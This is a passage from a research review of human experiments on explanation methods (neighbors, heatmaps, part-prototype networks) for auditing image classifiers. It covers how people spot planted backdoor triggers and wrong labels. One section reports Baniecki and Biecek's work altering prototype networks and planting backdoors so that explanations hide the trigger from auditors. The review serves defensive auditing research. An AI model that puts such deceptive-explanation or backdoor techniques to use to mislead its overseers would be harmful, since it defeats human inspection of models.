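Retrieved images did about as well as the best synthesized ones when the trigger was an everyday object, but much worse when it was an artificial patch. This makes sense, because a collection of natural images may contain many forks but nothing that closely resembles a particular green star. None of the methods worked when the trigger was a style.

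Recognition rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the trigger. With the retrained generator, everyone recognized the sandwich but only 1% recognized the fork. A different set of 12 triggers could therefore change the ranking of the methods. The advantage of the combined display over the best single method was also too small to be statistically significant.

The test was easier than a real audit because participants knew that a trigger existed and only had to recognize it in a list. Nobody inspected a clean model, so the study did not measure how often people raise false alarms. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise naturally.

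### The 2024 competition

The team then invited others to beat the 49% result. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on four entries, each tested on 100 crowdworkers with the same 12 triggers. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of the retrained image generator. For every patch and object trigger, at least one method from the original study or the competition helped people recognize it, but the style triggers remained difficult.

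A second challenge was closer to an open search because entrants had no list of options. The classifier contained four more object triggers that the organizers had kept secret, and entrants could use any means to identify them. However, the entrants were researchers with their own tools, and they knew which classes the triggers affected. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organizers' results page, reports that two entries identified all four triggers, two identified three, and an entry that used SNAFUE identified one.

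SNAFUE's wrong guesses suggest why retrieved images can mislead. For the class "drum", the secret trigger was a carrot and the guess was a barrel. For "punching bag", the trigger was a potted plant and the guess was boxing gloves. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so the images probably pointed to features that the classifier would have associated with those classes even without the poisoning. An auditor looking for poison has to tell these ordinary associations from planted ones.

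Both entries that found all four triggers compare the poisoned model with a clean one. Yun and colleagues' method looks for differences between the two models' predictions, while TextCAVs ranks words by how much more sensitive the poisoned model is to them than the clean model is. Someone auditing a classifier of common objects can often find a clean model for comparison, but there may be none for a specialized medical collection.

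### Heatmaps and retrieved examples

In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) asked 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning to judge whether whole classifiers were poisoned. One group of five saw heatmaps of clean images and was right 52% of the time. Another five saw images altered to make the classifier err and were right 68% of the time. The last five saw a version of these altered images designed to make the trigger's colors stand out, and were right 89% of the time.

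The heatmaps were at a disadvantage because they can mark only what is in an image, and these images did not contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 heatmap methods on images that did contain it, but they scored those maps with software, so the results can't be compared with the participants' answers.

No published study appears to have directly compared exemplar explanations with feature attributions for finding poisoned data. The work that comes closest to testing exemplars, *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets* (2020), had no participants. It explains a prediction by finding a smallest set of training examples whose removal would change it, and this set was clearly smaller when the data contained poison. An auditor could read a short list quickly, and its length could be a warning even if every image on it looked normal.

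## Judging whether a prediction is wrong

An auditor can also start from a classifier's output instead of its training data. In accept-or-reject experiments, participants see an image and the classifier's label for it, usually with a confidence score and sometimes with an explanation. They say whether the label is right. Rejecting a wrong label is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm.

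Judging whether a prediction is wrong is the most studied stand-in for auditing training data, largely because it is convenient. Benchmark images come with labels, so researchers can score every answer. The classifier makes its own mistakes, so they don't have to plant any. They can also use the same question to test heatmaps, nearest neighbors and prototypes.

The drawback is that participants can judge a prediction correctly without learning anything about the training data. One classifier labeled a photograph of an ibex "parachute" because the clouds and blue sky resembled those in its training photographs of parachutes. Anyone who recognizes a wild goat will reject that label, even without noticing that the retrieved parachute photographs have similar skies, but someone repairing the training data would need to notice the resemblance.

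### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In their 2021 study, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested 320 laypeople, about half on ImageNet photographs and half on Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. Each person used one type of display, saw the classifier's confidence and answered 30 scored questions. Besides GradCAM, the heatmaps included Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that keeps the class score high, and a map of the most eye-catching object, which does not use the classifier.

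| Shown with the confidence score | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbors | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Before each question, all participants saw a definition of the predicted class and three randomly chosen training photographs from that class. Even the group without explanations had therefore seen examples, so the table shows the effect of adding the most similar ones.

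On ImageNet, the neighbors were significantly better than GradCAM and the eye-catching-object map, but the researchers report no significant advantage over confidence alone. On dogs, the neighbors were significantly worse than confidence alone. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the evidence for these two differences from confidence alone is closer in strength than the significance results suggest, since the gain on ImageNet is about 2.0 standard errors and the loss on dogs is about 1.7.

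Two thirds of the labels in the experiment were wrong, so a person who rejected everything would have scored about 67%. Every dog group did worse than that. Separating the right and wrong labels shows why. These are the rates for natural photographs, half of which had the right label:

| Display | ImageNet: hits / false alarms | Dogs: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 60.8% / 14.4% | 41.7% / 24.9% |
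| GradCAM | 59.4% / 10.9% | 39.5% / 22.2% |
| Three neighbors | 63.3% / 10.7% | 33.0% / 20.4% |

On ImageNet, neighbors raised the hit rate and lowered the false alarm rate. On dogs, they reduced false alarms but reduced hits by twice as much, because people accepted more of both the correct and incorrect labels.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen attribute the difference to how similar the classes look. When the classifier called a bee eater a lorikeet, the neighbors were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that bee eaters lack, so they were evidence against the label. When it mistook a Bernese mountain dog for a Gordon setter, the neighbors were setters that a layperson could hardly tell from the Bernese. The software took all three neighbors from the predicted class, so none of them showed another breed.

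Results for the slightly altered adversarial photographs differed between ImageNet and dogs in the same way. On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbors rejected 75.1% of the wrong labels for these images, about four percentage points more than people shown only the model's confidence. On dogs, showing confidence alone worked best. The published averages imply that people rejected about 68% of the wrong labels with confidence alone and 58% with neighbors.

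Even on ImageNet, how much neighbors helped depended on the classifier's confidence. When the classifier was wrong with low confidence, people who saw neighbors caught 88.6% of the errors, compared with 78.6% for people who didn't. When it was wrong with high confidence, the rates were 44.8% and 43.2%. Each figure is based on only about 100 answers, but together they suggest that neighbors mainly help people catch errors that a low confidence score would have flagged anyway.

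The dog result also depends on how common errors are. When the researchers reweighted the answers to match the original dataset, people shown nearest neighbors had the highest accuracy on natural dog photographs, at 82.9%. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence scored 81.1%, and the other groups scored lower than the rule. After reweighting, about 71% of the photographs had a correct label and high confidence. People shown neighbors accepted 97.5% of those labels, compared with 86.7% for people shown only the confidence score. Their tendency to accept labels had made them poor at catching errors in the experiment, but it raised their accuracy once most labels were correct.

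The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw neighbors were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. They were experts in explanation methods, not in the things photographed, and those who saw neighbors scored about the same as laypeople. The groups were very small, and no group saw only the model's confidence.

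Some judgments counted as mistakes may have been correct. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found that, among ImageNet photographs classified with medium confidence, about 63% of those misjudged by people who were shown nearest neighbors had debatable benchmark labels. An auditor who disagrees with such a label is marked wrong under accept-or-reject scoring, but in a data audit that disagreement could be a useful finding.

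### Marking the parts that match

A whole photograph doesn't show which similarities led the software to retrieve it. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) addressed this by marking the corresponding parts. Its classifiers first find the 50 training photographs most similar overall to the one being classified. They then divide each photograph into 49 patches, re-rank the 50 by the similarity of five pairs of patches, and choose the most common class among the top 20. Users see up to five neighbors from that class, with boxes around the matching patches.

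These are part of the classification itself, unlike the neighbors in the 2021 study. The boxes can still mark a patch of background, because the software chooses the patches without being given the bird's location.

The researchers tested the displays on 355 people with bird photographs and 354 with ImageNet, about 60 for each display. Half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw the re-ranked neighbors without boxes, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of the choice of neighbors. The two re-ranking methods, CHM and EMD, find matching patches in different ways.

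Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also published how often people accepted the labels. Where they don't give hit and false-alarm rates directly, the acceptance rate and the accuracy are enough to calculate them. For birds, the results are:

| Display | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.5% | 41.2% | 10.1% | 1.05 |
| Neighbors by overall similarity | 64.8% | 33.2% | 3.7% | 1.35 |
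| CHM neighbors without boxes | 65.7% | 38.8% | 7.3% | 1.17 |
| CHM neighbors with boxes | 69.7% | 53.5% | 14.0% | 1.17 |
| EMD neighbors without boxes | 64.1% | 35.4% | 7.1% | 1.09 |
| EMD neighbors with boxes | 67.6% | 50.3% | 15.1% | 1.04 |

People shown boxes were significantly more accurate than every other group. People shown ordinary neighbors caught fewer errors than people shown no explanation. The researchers conclude that ordinary neighbors tend to lead people to trust wrong labels and that boxes help people reject them.

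The last column of the table suggests a different reading. It gives a standard measure from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones from the general willingness to reject. With $h$ for the hit rate, $f$ for the false-alarm rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f) .$$

Someone who guesses rejects right and wrong labels at equal rates, so their $d'$ is 0 however often they reject. For both re-ranking methods, $d'$ is about the same with and without boxes. The boxes apparently made people more willing to reject labels but no better at telling which ones were wrong. Accuracy still rose because people who saw neighbors without boxes had accepted more than three quarters of the labels when only half were right.

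This calculation uses group averages and assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong labels follow normal curves with the same spread, so small differences mean little. Comparisons between methods are also weaker than comparisons with and without boxes, because each method used its own classifier and photographs. The high $d'$ for ordinary neighbors may partly reflect easier photographs.

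Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen offer two reasons for the extra rejections. The re-ranked neighbors are more varied, so they are more likely to include a bird that visibly differs from the one being classified. A box around background or an uninformative patch may also make the match look unconvincing. In one example, the ordinary-neighbor classifier and the CHM classifier both mislabeled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw ordinary neighbors accepted the label, while all three who saw boxes rejected it.

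If the second reason is correct, boxes could help people audit training data. Boxes that repeatedly land on a branch or the sky suggest a confounder. But participants only had to accept or reject the label, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone noticed such a pattern.

On ImageNet, people without an explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for those with ordinary neighbors. The boxes made no significant difference. The hit rate, calculated as before, was about 71% without an explanation and 56% with ordinary neighbors.

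This seems to contradict the 2021 result, in which neighbors did best on ImageNet. The 2021 experiment is the better test of whether adding neighbors helps, because it used the same classifier and photographs for every display. In the 2022 experiment, the people without explanations judged a different classifier's predictions, which the researchers acknowledge could have influenced accuracy. Even so, the 2022 result is a reason not to expect neighbors to help with familiar objects every time.

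### Neighbors from rival classes

Neighbors taken only from the predicted class leave out half of the comparison. To decide between species $A$ and species $B$ for a photograph $x$, one needs the odds

$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} .$$

Photographs of $A$ help a person judge how well $x$ fits $A$, but a good fit is weak evidence for $A$ if $x$ fits $B$ even better. People can think of the alternatives themselves when the objects are familiar, but not when the alternative is a species they have never heard of.

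*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed showing people alternatives to the predicted class by displaying the nearest neighbor from each of the classifier's five most probable classes. The study compared this with showing five neighbors from the predicted class alone, so both groups saw the same number of training photographs. The participants were volunteers from the researchers' institution, 33 who saw neighbors from the predicted class alone and 27 who saw neighbors from all five classes. Each judged 30 predictions about birds.

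| Neighbors shown | Accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | All labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted class | 54.6% | 91.0% | 22.3% | 85.2% |
| One from each of five classes | 64.6% | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.8% |

When people saw neighbors from only the predicted class, they accepted more than three quarters of the wrong labels. When they also saw neighbors from rival classes, they accepted about half, but their false-alarm rate rose from 9.0% to 20.2%.

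In this study, people seem to have become somewhat better at telling right predictions from wrong ones ($d'$ rises from 0.58 to 0.82), as well as more willing to reject predictions. That fits the argument about odds, although 60 people are few for such a comparison. The study had no group without explanations, so it shows that displaying rival classes is better than displaying the predicted class alone, but not that either display is better than none.

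The display can reveal the right answer only if the true class is among the five shown. The researchers' original bird classifier ranked the true species first for 85.9% of photographs and in its top five for 97.5%, so when it was wrong, the true species was still in the top five about 82% of the time. In the other cases, all five neighbors would belong to wrong species. A person might correctly reject the label because none of them match, or wrongly pick the closest one.

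Comparing neighbors across classes can also reveal faults in the data. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained a second network to judge whether two photographs show the same class. When they examined its mistakes on a collection of car photographs, they found several pairs of identical images with different labels, so at least one label in each pair was wrong. The researchers found these pairs themselves, so we don't know how often participants would spot them. But neighbors from the predicted class alone would all have had the same label, so they would not have revealed the conflict.

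### Prototypes and belief in wrong predictions

Part-prototype networks show the matching parts that determine a prediction, which might make them better suited to this task. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested two of these networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, against two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether one is present in the image. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and this evidence can be displayed as a heatmap.

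They recruited 50 people online for each combination of method and task, 950 in all. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. The researchers hid the name of the predicted species, so participants had to rely on the explanation. For birds, the share of predictions that participants believed was:

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference (percentage points) |
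|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency of people given an explanation to believe the prediction. But they had no group without explanations, because hiding the labels would have left that group with nothing to judge. People may agree with a machine's prediction more than half of the time whatever they are shown, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations caused the belief. The 2021 dog study is better evidence that explanations make people more likely to believe predictions, because the group shown only the model's confidence accepted fewer labels than the group shown neighbors.

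In the table, ProtoPNet separated right from wrong predictions best, and BagNet was close behind. ProtoTree and GradCAM hardly separated them at all, so neither prototypes nor heatmaps were consistently better as a group.

In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the classifier was right, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the classifier was wrong, their accuracy fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. The researchers didn't test ProtoPNet or ProtoTree on wrong predictions in this task, though those results would have been more useful to an auditor.

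GradCAM ranked first when people compared four explanations but did poorly when they saw only one. This fits the argument for showing rival classes, since a heatmap that looks reasonable alone may look weak beside a better one. But GradCAM's advantage disappeared when the classifier was wrong, so the result may only mean that heatmaps for right predictions stand out visually.

Participants' similarity ratings also had little relation to the prototype networks' similarity scores. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, and there was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. If a network's scores don't reflect what people see as similar, a matching patch that convinces a person is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

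*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to how HIVE presented prototypes. HIVE separated them by class and hid the numbers that show how strongly each one responds, although many of these networks combine all of that information. HIVE also asked people for detailed ratings of vague qualities, which the paper calls unreliable. This objection weakens the evidence about similarity more than the evidence about belief in wrong predictions. The hidden numbers might have helped participants in both tasks, but Kim and colleagues had removed most of the technical detail after pilot studies, and a full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with heatmaps, scores and weights.

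Participants liked having explanations regardless of how well they did with them, so people's preference for an explanation is poor evidence that it helps them find errors. On average, participants said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. After seeing their scores, they rated their own understanding slightly lower.

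### Handwritten digits and heartbeats

In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge right and wrong classifications of handwritten digits from MNIST. People rated the wrong ones as closer to correct when they also saw similar training digits. That rating is reasonable if the neighbors show that a badly written 4 looks like a 9. Seeing the resemblance helps people understand the classifier, but it could lead an auditor to excuse an error that needs attention.

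*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested 96 people on MNIST, whose digits almost everyone is an expert at reading, and on Kannada-MNIST, whose digits are in a southern Indian script the participants did not know. With the unfamiliar script, their judgments of correctness and of the explanations' helpfulness changed markedly. This supports the view that the contrast between the ImageNet and dog-breed results reflects what people know, because the type of task and explanation stayed the same.

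Familiarity within a set of classes may matter less. In the 2021 study, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked participants before each question whether they already knew the class, though someone who has heard of a dog breed may not be able to recognize it. When participants saw nearest neighbors, their accuracy was only 2.1 percentage points higher for known classes on ImageNet, and 1.4 points lower on dogs.

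Physicians reading electrocardiograms have the kind of knowledge these laypeople lacked. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) introduces an interface for a heartbeat classifier. It shows a heartbeat's nearest neighbors individually and in summary, and lets the user change the signal to see how the prediction responds. Fourteen physicians were better able to relate the classifier's uncertainty to medically relevant factors with this interface than with one that showed feature importance.

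This is closer to an audit than a yes-or-no answer is, because the physicians could reason about why the classifier was unsure. But they had both neighbors and an editor, so we can't credit the benefit to neighbors alone. The result is also about how they reasoned, not what share of the wrong predictions they caught.

### When neighbors are likely to help

The bird experiments used about as many wrong labels as right ones, but the classifiers were right about 85% of the time. The next table applies the measured rates to 1,000 predictions, 150 of them wrong, again assuming that people would behave the same way.

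| Display | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (2022) | 62 | 86 | 42% |
| Neighbors by overall similarity (2022) | 50 | 32 | 61% |
| CHM neighbors with boxes (2022) | 80 | 119 | 40% |
| Neighbors from the predicted class (2023) | 33 | 77 | 30% |
| Neighbors from five classes (2023) | 74 | 172 | 30% |

Boxes or rival classes are the better choice for an auditor who can recheck every rejected label, because they help people find more errors. If nobody will recheck the labels, ordinary neighbors do the least damage in the 2022 results, although people using them missed two thirds of the errors. The 2022 and 2023 figures are not directly comparable. Both studies tested neighbors from only the predicted class, but their results still differ a good deal, probably because the participants and classifiers differed.

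More accurate classifiers make the task harder. If only 30 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, a person shown neighbors from five classes would reject about 15 of them and 196 correct ones, a precision of 7%. The remaining errors might also be harder to spot, which would lower the hit rate.

One response is to have software accept the classifier's confident predictions and people judge the rest. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen estimated that on ImageNet this would be 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than software alone. On birds, the estimated change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points with ordinary neighbors to a gain of 0.8 with CHM boxes. However, people don't check the confident predictions, and a classifier that relies on a confounder can be confidently wrong.

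Nearest neighbors are most likely to help when the auditor can tell the predicted class from its likely alternatives. A layperson can tell a bee eater from a lorikeet, but may need photographs of both breeds to tell a mountain dog from a setter. If the auditor still can't tell the breeds apart with the photographs, a specialist will probably help more than another display.

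## When a similar-looking example misleads

An auditor who can tell the classes apart may still draw the wrong conclusion from a retrieved photograph. Suppose a network labels a new photograph "red-bellied woodpecker" and the display pairs it with a training photograph of a bird with the same red crown. The auditor concludes that the network used the crown, but it may have relied on the pale sky behind both birds.

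The auditor can test this conclusion as they would a suspected confounder, by recoloring the crown or replacing the sky and checking which edit lowers the similarity score.

Misreading an accurate display is a different problem, and expertise can help with it. In the dog-breed experiment, a breeder could have rejected "Gordon setter" by comparing the neighbors with the Bernese mountain dog. An ornithologist could not do the same with the woodpecker, because both birds have red crowns and nothing on the screen draws attention to the sky.

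### Similarity to a network and to a person

Part-prototype displays are reliable only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) found exceptions in both directions in ProtoPNets trained on the CUB bird dataset.

They first took correctly classified photographs in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head. They then searched for a slight change $\delta$ to the pixels that would move the match to the stomach:

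$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 8/255} \;\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c \in T} a_c(x+\delta) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S} a_c(x+\delta) .$$

Here $a_c$ is the prototype's similarity to cell $c$, $S$ contains the cells at the head, and $T$ contains those at the stomach. The limit on $\delta$ keeps each pixel within 8 brightness levels of its original value, on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too small a change for people to see. In one published example, the head prototype then matched the stomach with a higher score than its original match to the head, and the network still named the right species. An auditor would at least notice that a head and a stomach don't match.

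The second experiment is more worrying because the display looks normal. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their training photographs as JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. Compressed test photographs of these species matched the networks' prototypes well, but the uncompressed originals had much lower similarity scores. Accuracy also dropped on the originals, so the networks had apparently learned to use the compression as a cue.

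Compression was therefore a confounder, and the same problem could easily arise in any dataset that combines images from several sources. An auditor would see one bird's head paired with another and have no reason to object. However, the experiment doesn't show that head shape was irrelevant, because a score can depend on both shape and compression.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images) and varied training images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate. They did not run a test with people, so we don't know whether these networks' displays mislead auditors less often.

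*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* measured how often people see the similarity that a network computes. Crowdworkers viewed images of birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and related animals. They judged whether a prototype showed a relevant part of its subject and whether the prototype matched the image region that activated it. In a third task, they guessed which class the network had predicted.

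| Network | Prototype judged acceptable | Match judged similar | Network's choice guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The values in the middle column may be somewhat too low. Workers compared two matches at a time and could choose one, both or neither, so they may have passed over a mediocre match because a better one was beside it. Still, workers rejected more than half of the matches for every network, even when they found nearly all of its prototypes clear.

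The good results in the last column are weak evidence that people understood the reasons for the network's choices. The display listed a class number and a relative confidence for each of ten prototypes, so a worker could guess the output correctly by adding up the numbers without looking at the pictures. The researchers also used only images for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's choice.

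Most of the rejected matches would probably not mislead an auditor, since a visible mismatch is a warning. The matches that people accept are the dangerous ones, and the study didn't test whether the network had used the resemblance that people saw in them.

An accurate network can still make poor matches because it only has to rank the classes correctly. If the nearest fox prototype is at a distance of 8 and the nearest wolf prototype is at 11, the network classifies the image as a fox, even though 8 may be too far for any visible likeness. In one test, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the animals with a single prototype for each of seven classes, but its matches looked very dissimilar.

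The rectangle that ProtoPNet draws around an activated area can also mislead. If the activation lies in the background on both sides of a bird, the rectangle includes the bird, so a background confounder looks like a body part. The researchers therefore outlined only the area with more than 70% activation. They used these outlines for every network, so they did not test whether people judge better with outlines than with rectangles.

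Knowing how a network reaches its decision may not be enough for people to tell whether the decision is right. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores. They also asked participants to pick the first step they disagreed with in a ProtoTree explanation. Participants judged predictions correctly 52.8% of the time, no better than chance, although they scored 86.5% on a test of how simple decision trees work.

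### Showing several patches for each prototype

A single patch often doesn't show whether the network responded to color or shape. *This looks like what?* notes that a second model could describe the shared feature in words, but cautions that the description would reflect what that model detects, which may not be what the classifier used.

Another option is to show more patches. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) replaces each prototype's single point with a ball and displays the training patches that fall inside it. The network gives every patch in the ball the same similarity score, so they all illustrate the prototype equally well. For one hummingbird, ProtoPNet's patch suggested the network had recognized a red throat. The larger set also included gray throats, which suggested the prototype stood for the gray head and the area where it meets the body.

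The researchers tested this display on crowdworkers, who saw explanations for the network's two most probable species for each of ten photographs and chose the one they thought it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with several patches per prototype and 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet's single patches, where guessing would give 50%. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups saw explanations from different networks. A fairer test would use one network and show some people one patch per prototype and others several.

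The task was also to predict the network's output, not to find a fault. Seeing more patches can help an auditor rule out a feature that varies among them, such as throat color, but it would not have revealed the JPEG confounder, because every training photograph of those species had the same JPEG traces.

### Prototypes altered on purpose

The mismatches so far have come from ordinary training or slight changes to the images. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) examined what someone with full control of a prototype network could do. They replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with patches from photographs of cars and adjusted the network to fit them. One version still classified 83.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 86.1% before the change. A version with patches from birds of other species classified 84.2% correctly.

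A headlight beside a bird's eye would make most auditors suspicious, but a patch from an unrelated bird might not. Even between birds and cars, Baniecki and Biecek could suggest links for several prototypes, such as black wings with black car doors. They warn that such guesses are a biased approximation of what the network has learned. People who look for a resemblance tend to find one, which Baniecki and Biecek call visual confirmation bias.

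They also planted backdoors in networks that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. In many of their examples, a trigger changed the prediction while the display highlighted other parts of the image as the reason. Looking through the prototypes beforehand may not reveal such a backdoor, because the images that illustrate the prototypes contain no triggers.

The study had no participants, so it shows that a deceptive display is possible but not how many auditors would be deceived. The risk is greatest for an auditor who receives a finished network from someone else. Baniecki and Biecek suggest two possible defenses, human feedback through ProtoPDebug and concept bottleneck models, but they tested neither against these attacks.

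### Top examples that change with the dataset

People often interpret a neuron by looking at the few examples that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that these examples can suggest a clear meaning that disappears with different data. BERT, a language model, can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences for which it was highest.

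In the same model, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three text collections. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates. Those from novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

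Geometry explains much of this. Each sentence is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and a neuron's value measures how far the point lies in one direction. BERT places sentences about similar things close together, so the points farthest in any direction tend to come from a few clusters and share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so each has different clusters at its edge. The Quora questions farthest in one direction may be about songs even if that direction has little to do with songs overall.

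To check how easily people see patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators read sets of ten sentences. Each set contained top sentences for a neuron, top sentences for a randomly chosen direction, or random sentences, and the annotators did not know which.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 |
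| Random sentences | 4 of 29 |

A random direction produced patterns as often as a neuron, so a clear pattern among the top examples isn't evidence that the unit has a meaning of its own. The annotators also varied widely, with one finding 40 patterns in 25 sets and another finding 23 patterns in 40 sets.

Neurons still carry some consistent information. The researchers divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. By chance, $2/5!$, or 1.7%, of neuron-word pairs would show a steady trend in a single collection. The researchers found a steady trend for 23% to 30% of the pairs in a single collection and for 1.9% in all four. A pair would almost never show a steady trend in all four by chance, so some of these relationships hold generally, but most trends in one collection don't carry over to all the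 others.

An auditor who judges a unit by one dataset could make the same mistake. If a unit's top patches from one hospital's X-rays all show fractures, the auditor may approve it even though it responds to a tag in another hospital's images. This example is hypothetical. The study covered only text, but it suggests looking for the same effect in images.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Comparing the top sentences with random ones wouldn't have exposed the illusion by itself, because the top sentences did have more in common. That comparison mainly guards against an auditor who would see a pattern in any set of sentences.

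Examples with lower activation could reveal more. Ten sentences are only 0.006% of the Quora collection, so they reveal little about how the neuron responds to the rest. If only 30% of the sentences in the top 1% were about songs, the chance that ten drawn at random from that band would all be about songs is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. The auditor would almost certainly see that the first interpretation was too narrow. The study didn't include such samples or ask anyone to find a fault, so it doesn't show whether such samples improve an audit.

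### Neighbors that change the auditor's own label

Neighbors can also affect how people see the image itself. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to say whether each of a series of photographs was about baseball, then predict whether a classifier would call it baseball. Everyone judged the first 20 photographs without neighbors. For the next 40, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbors, and the control group didn't.

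In the last block of 20 photographs, people with neighbors predicted the classifier's answer correctly for an average of 14.3, compared with 12.8 for the control group. But they would have scored 14 by always predicting that the classifier would be right, because it classified 14 photographs correctly in each block. People also seem to have followed the neighbors, since they did worse with them when few belonged to the class the classifier chose.

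People's own labels became less accurate once they saw nearest neighbors. Their accuracy was 98.9% beforehand, then 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two blocks, while the control group's stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, 99% of the control group gave the right label, but only 56% of the people with neighbors did.

Adding neighbors to the screen led people to give more wrong labels. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the photographs as the classifier did. Some may instead have mixed up the two questions and given the classifier's likely answer as their own.

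When the task is to judge a prediction, neighbors can lead people to accept a wrong one, but the dataset's labels stay as they were. In a label audit, the auditor's own answer becomes the new label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs are mislabeled and the auditor changes every label that looks wrong. With the accuracy that Glasgow and colleagues measured before neighbors and in the first block with them, the results would be:

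| | Without neighbors | With neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels corrected | 49 | 46 |
| Correct labels spoiled | 10 | 72 |
| Precision | 83% | 39% |

This is probably close to a worst case. The researchers chose photographs whose neighbors often belonged to the other class, and almost everyone can recognize baseball, so neighbors could not help much. Neighbors might improve the labels people give to unfamiliar birds or difficult radiographs.

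A second opinion may not fix the problem, because the same neighbors can mislead everyone who sees them. If each of three people had a 56% chance of labeling that photograph correctly, their majority would be right only 59% of the time. Neighbors that share a memorized wrong label are worse, because the auditor may adopt the error they were supposed to find.

A simple precaution is to record the auditor's label before showing the neighbors, then allow a revision and keep both answers. Someone can then recheck the photographs whose labels the auditor changed. Glasgow and colleagues had participants label the photographs with the neighbors already on screen, so their study doesn't show how well this would work.

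### Similar cases that reassure without informing

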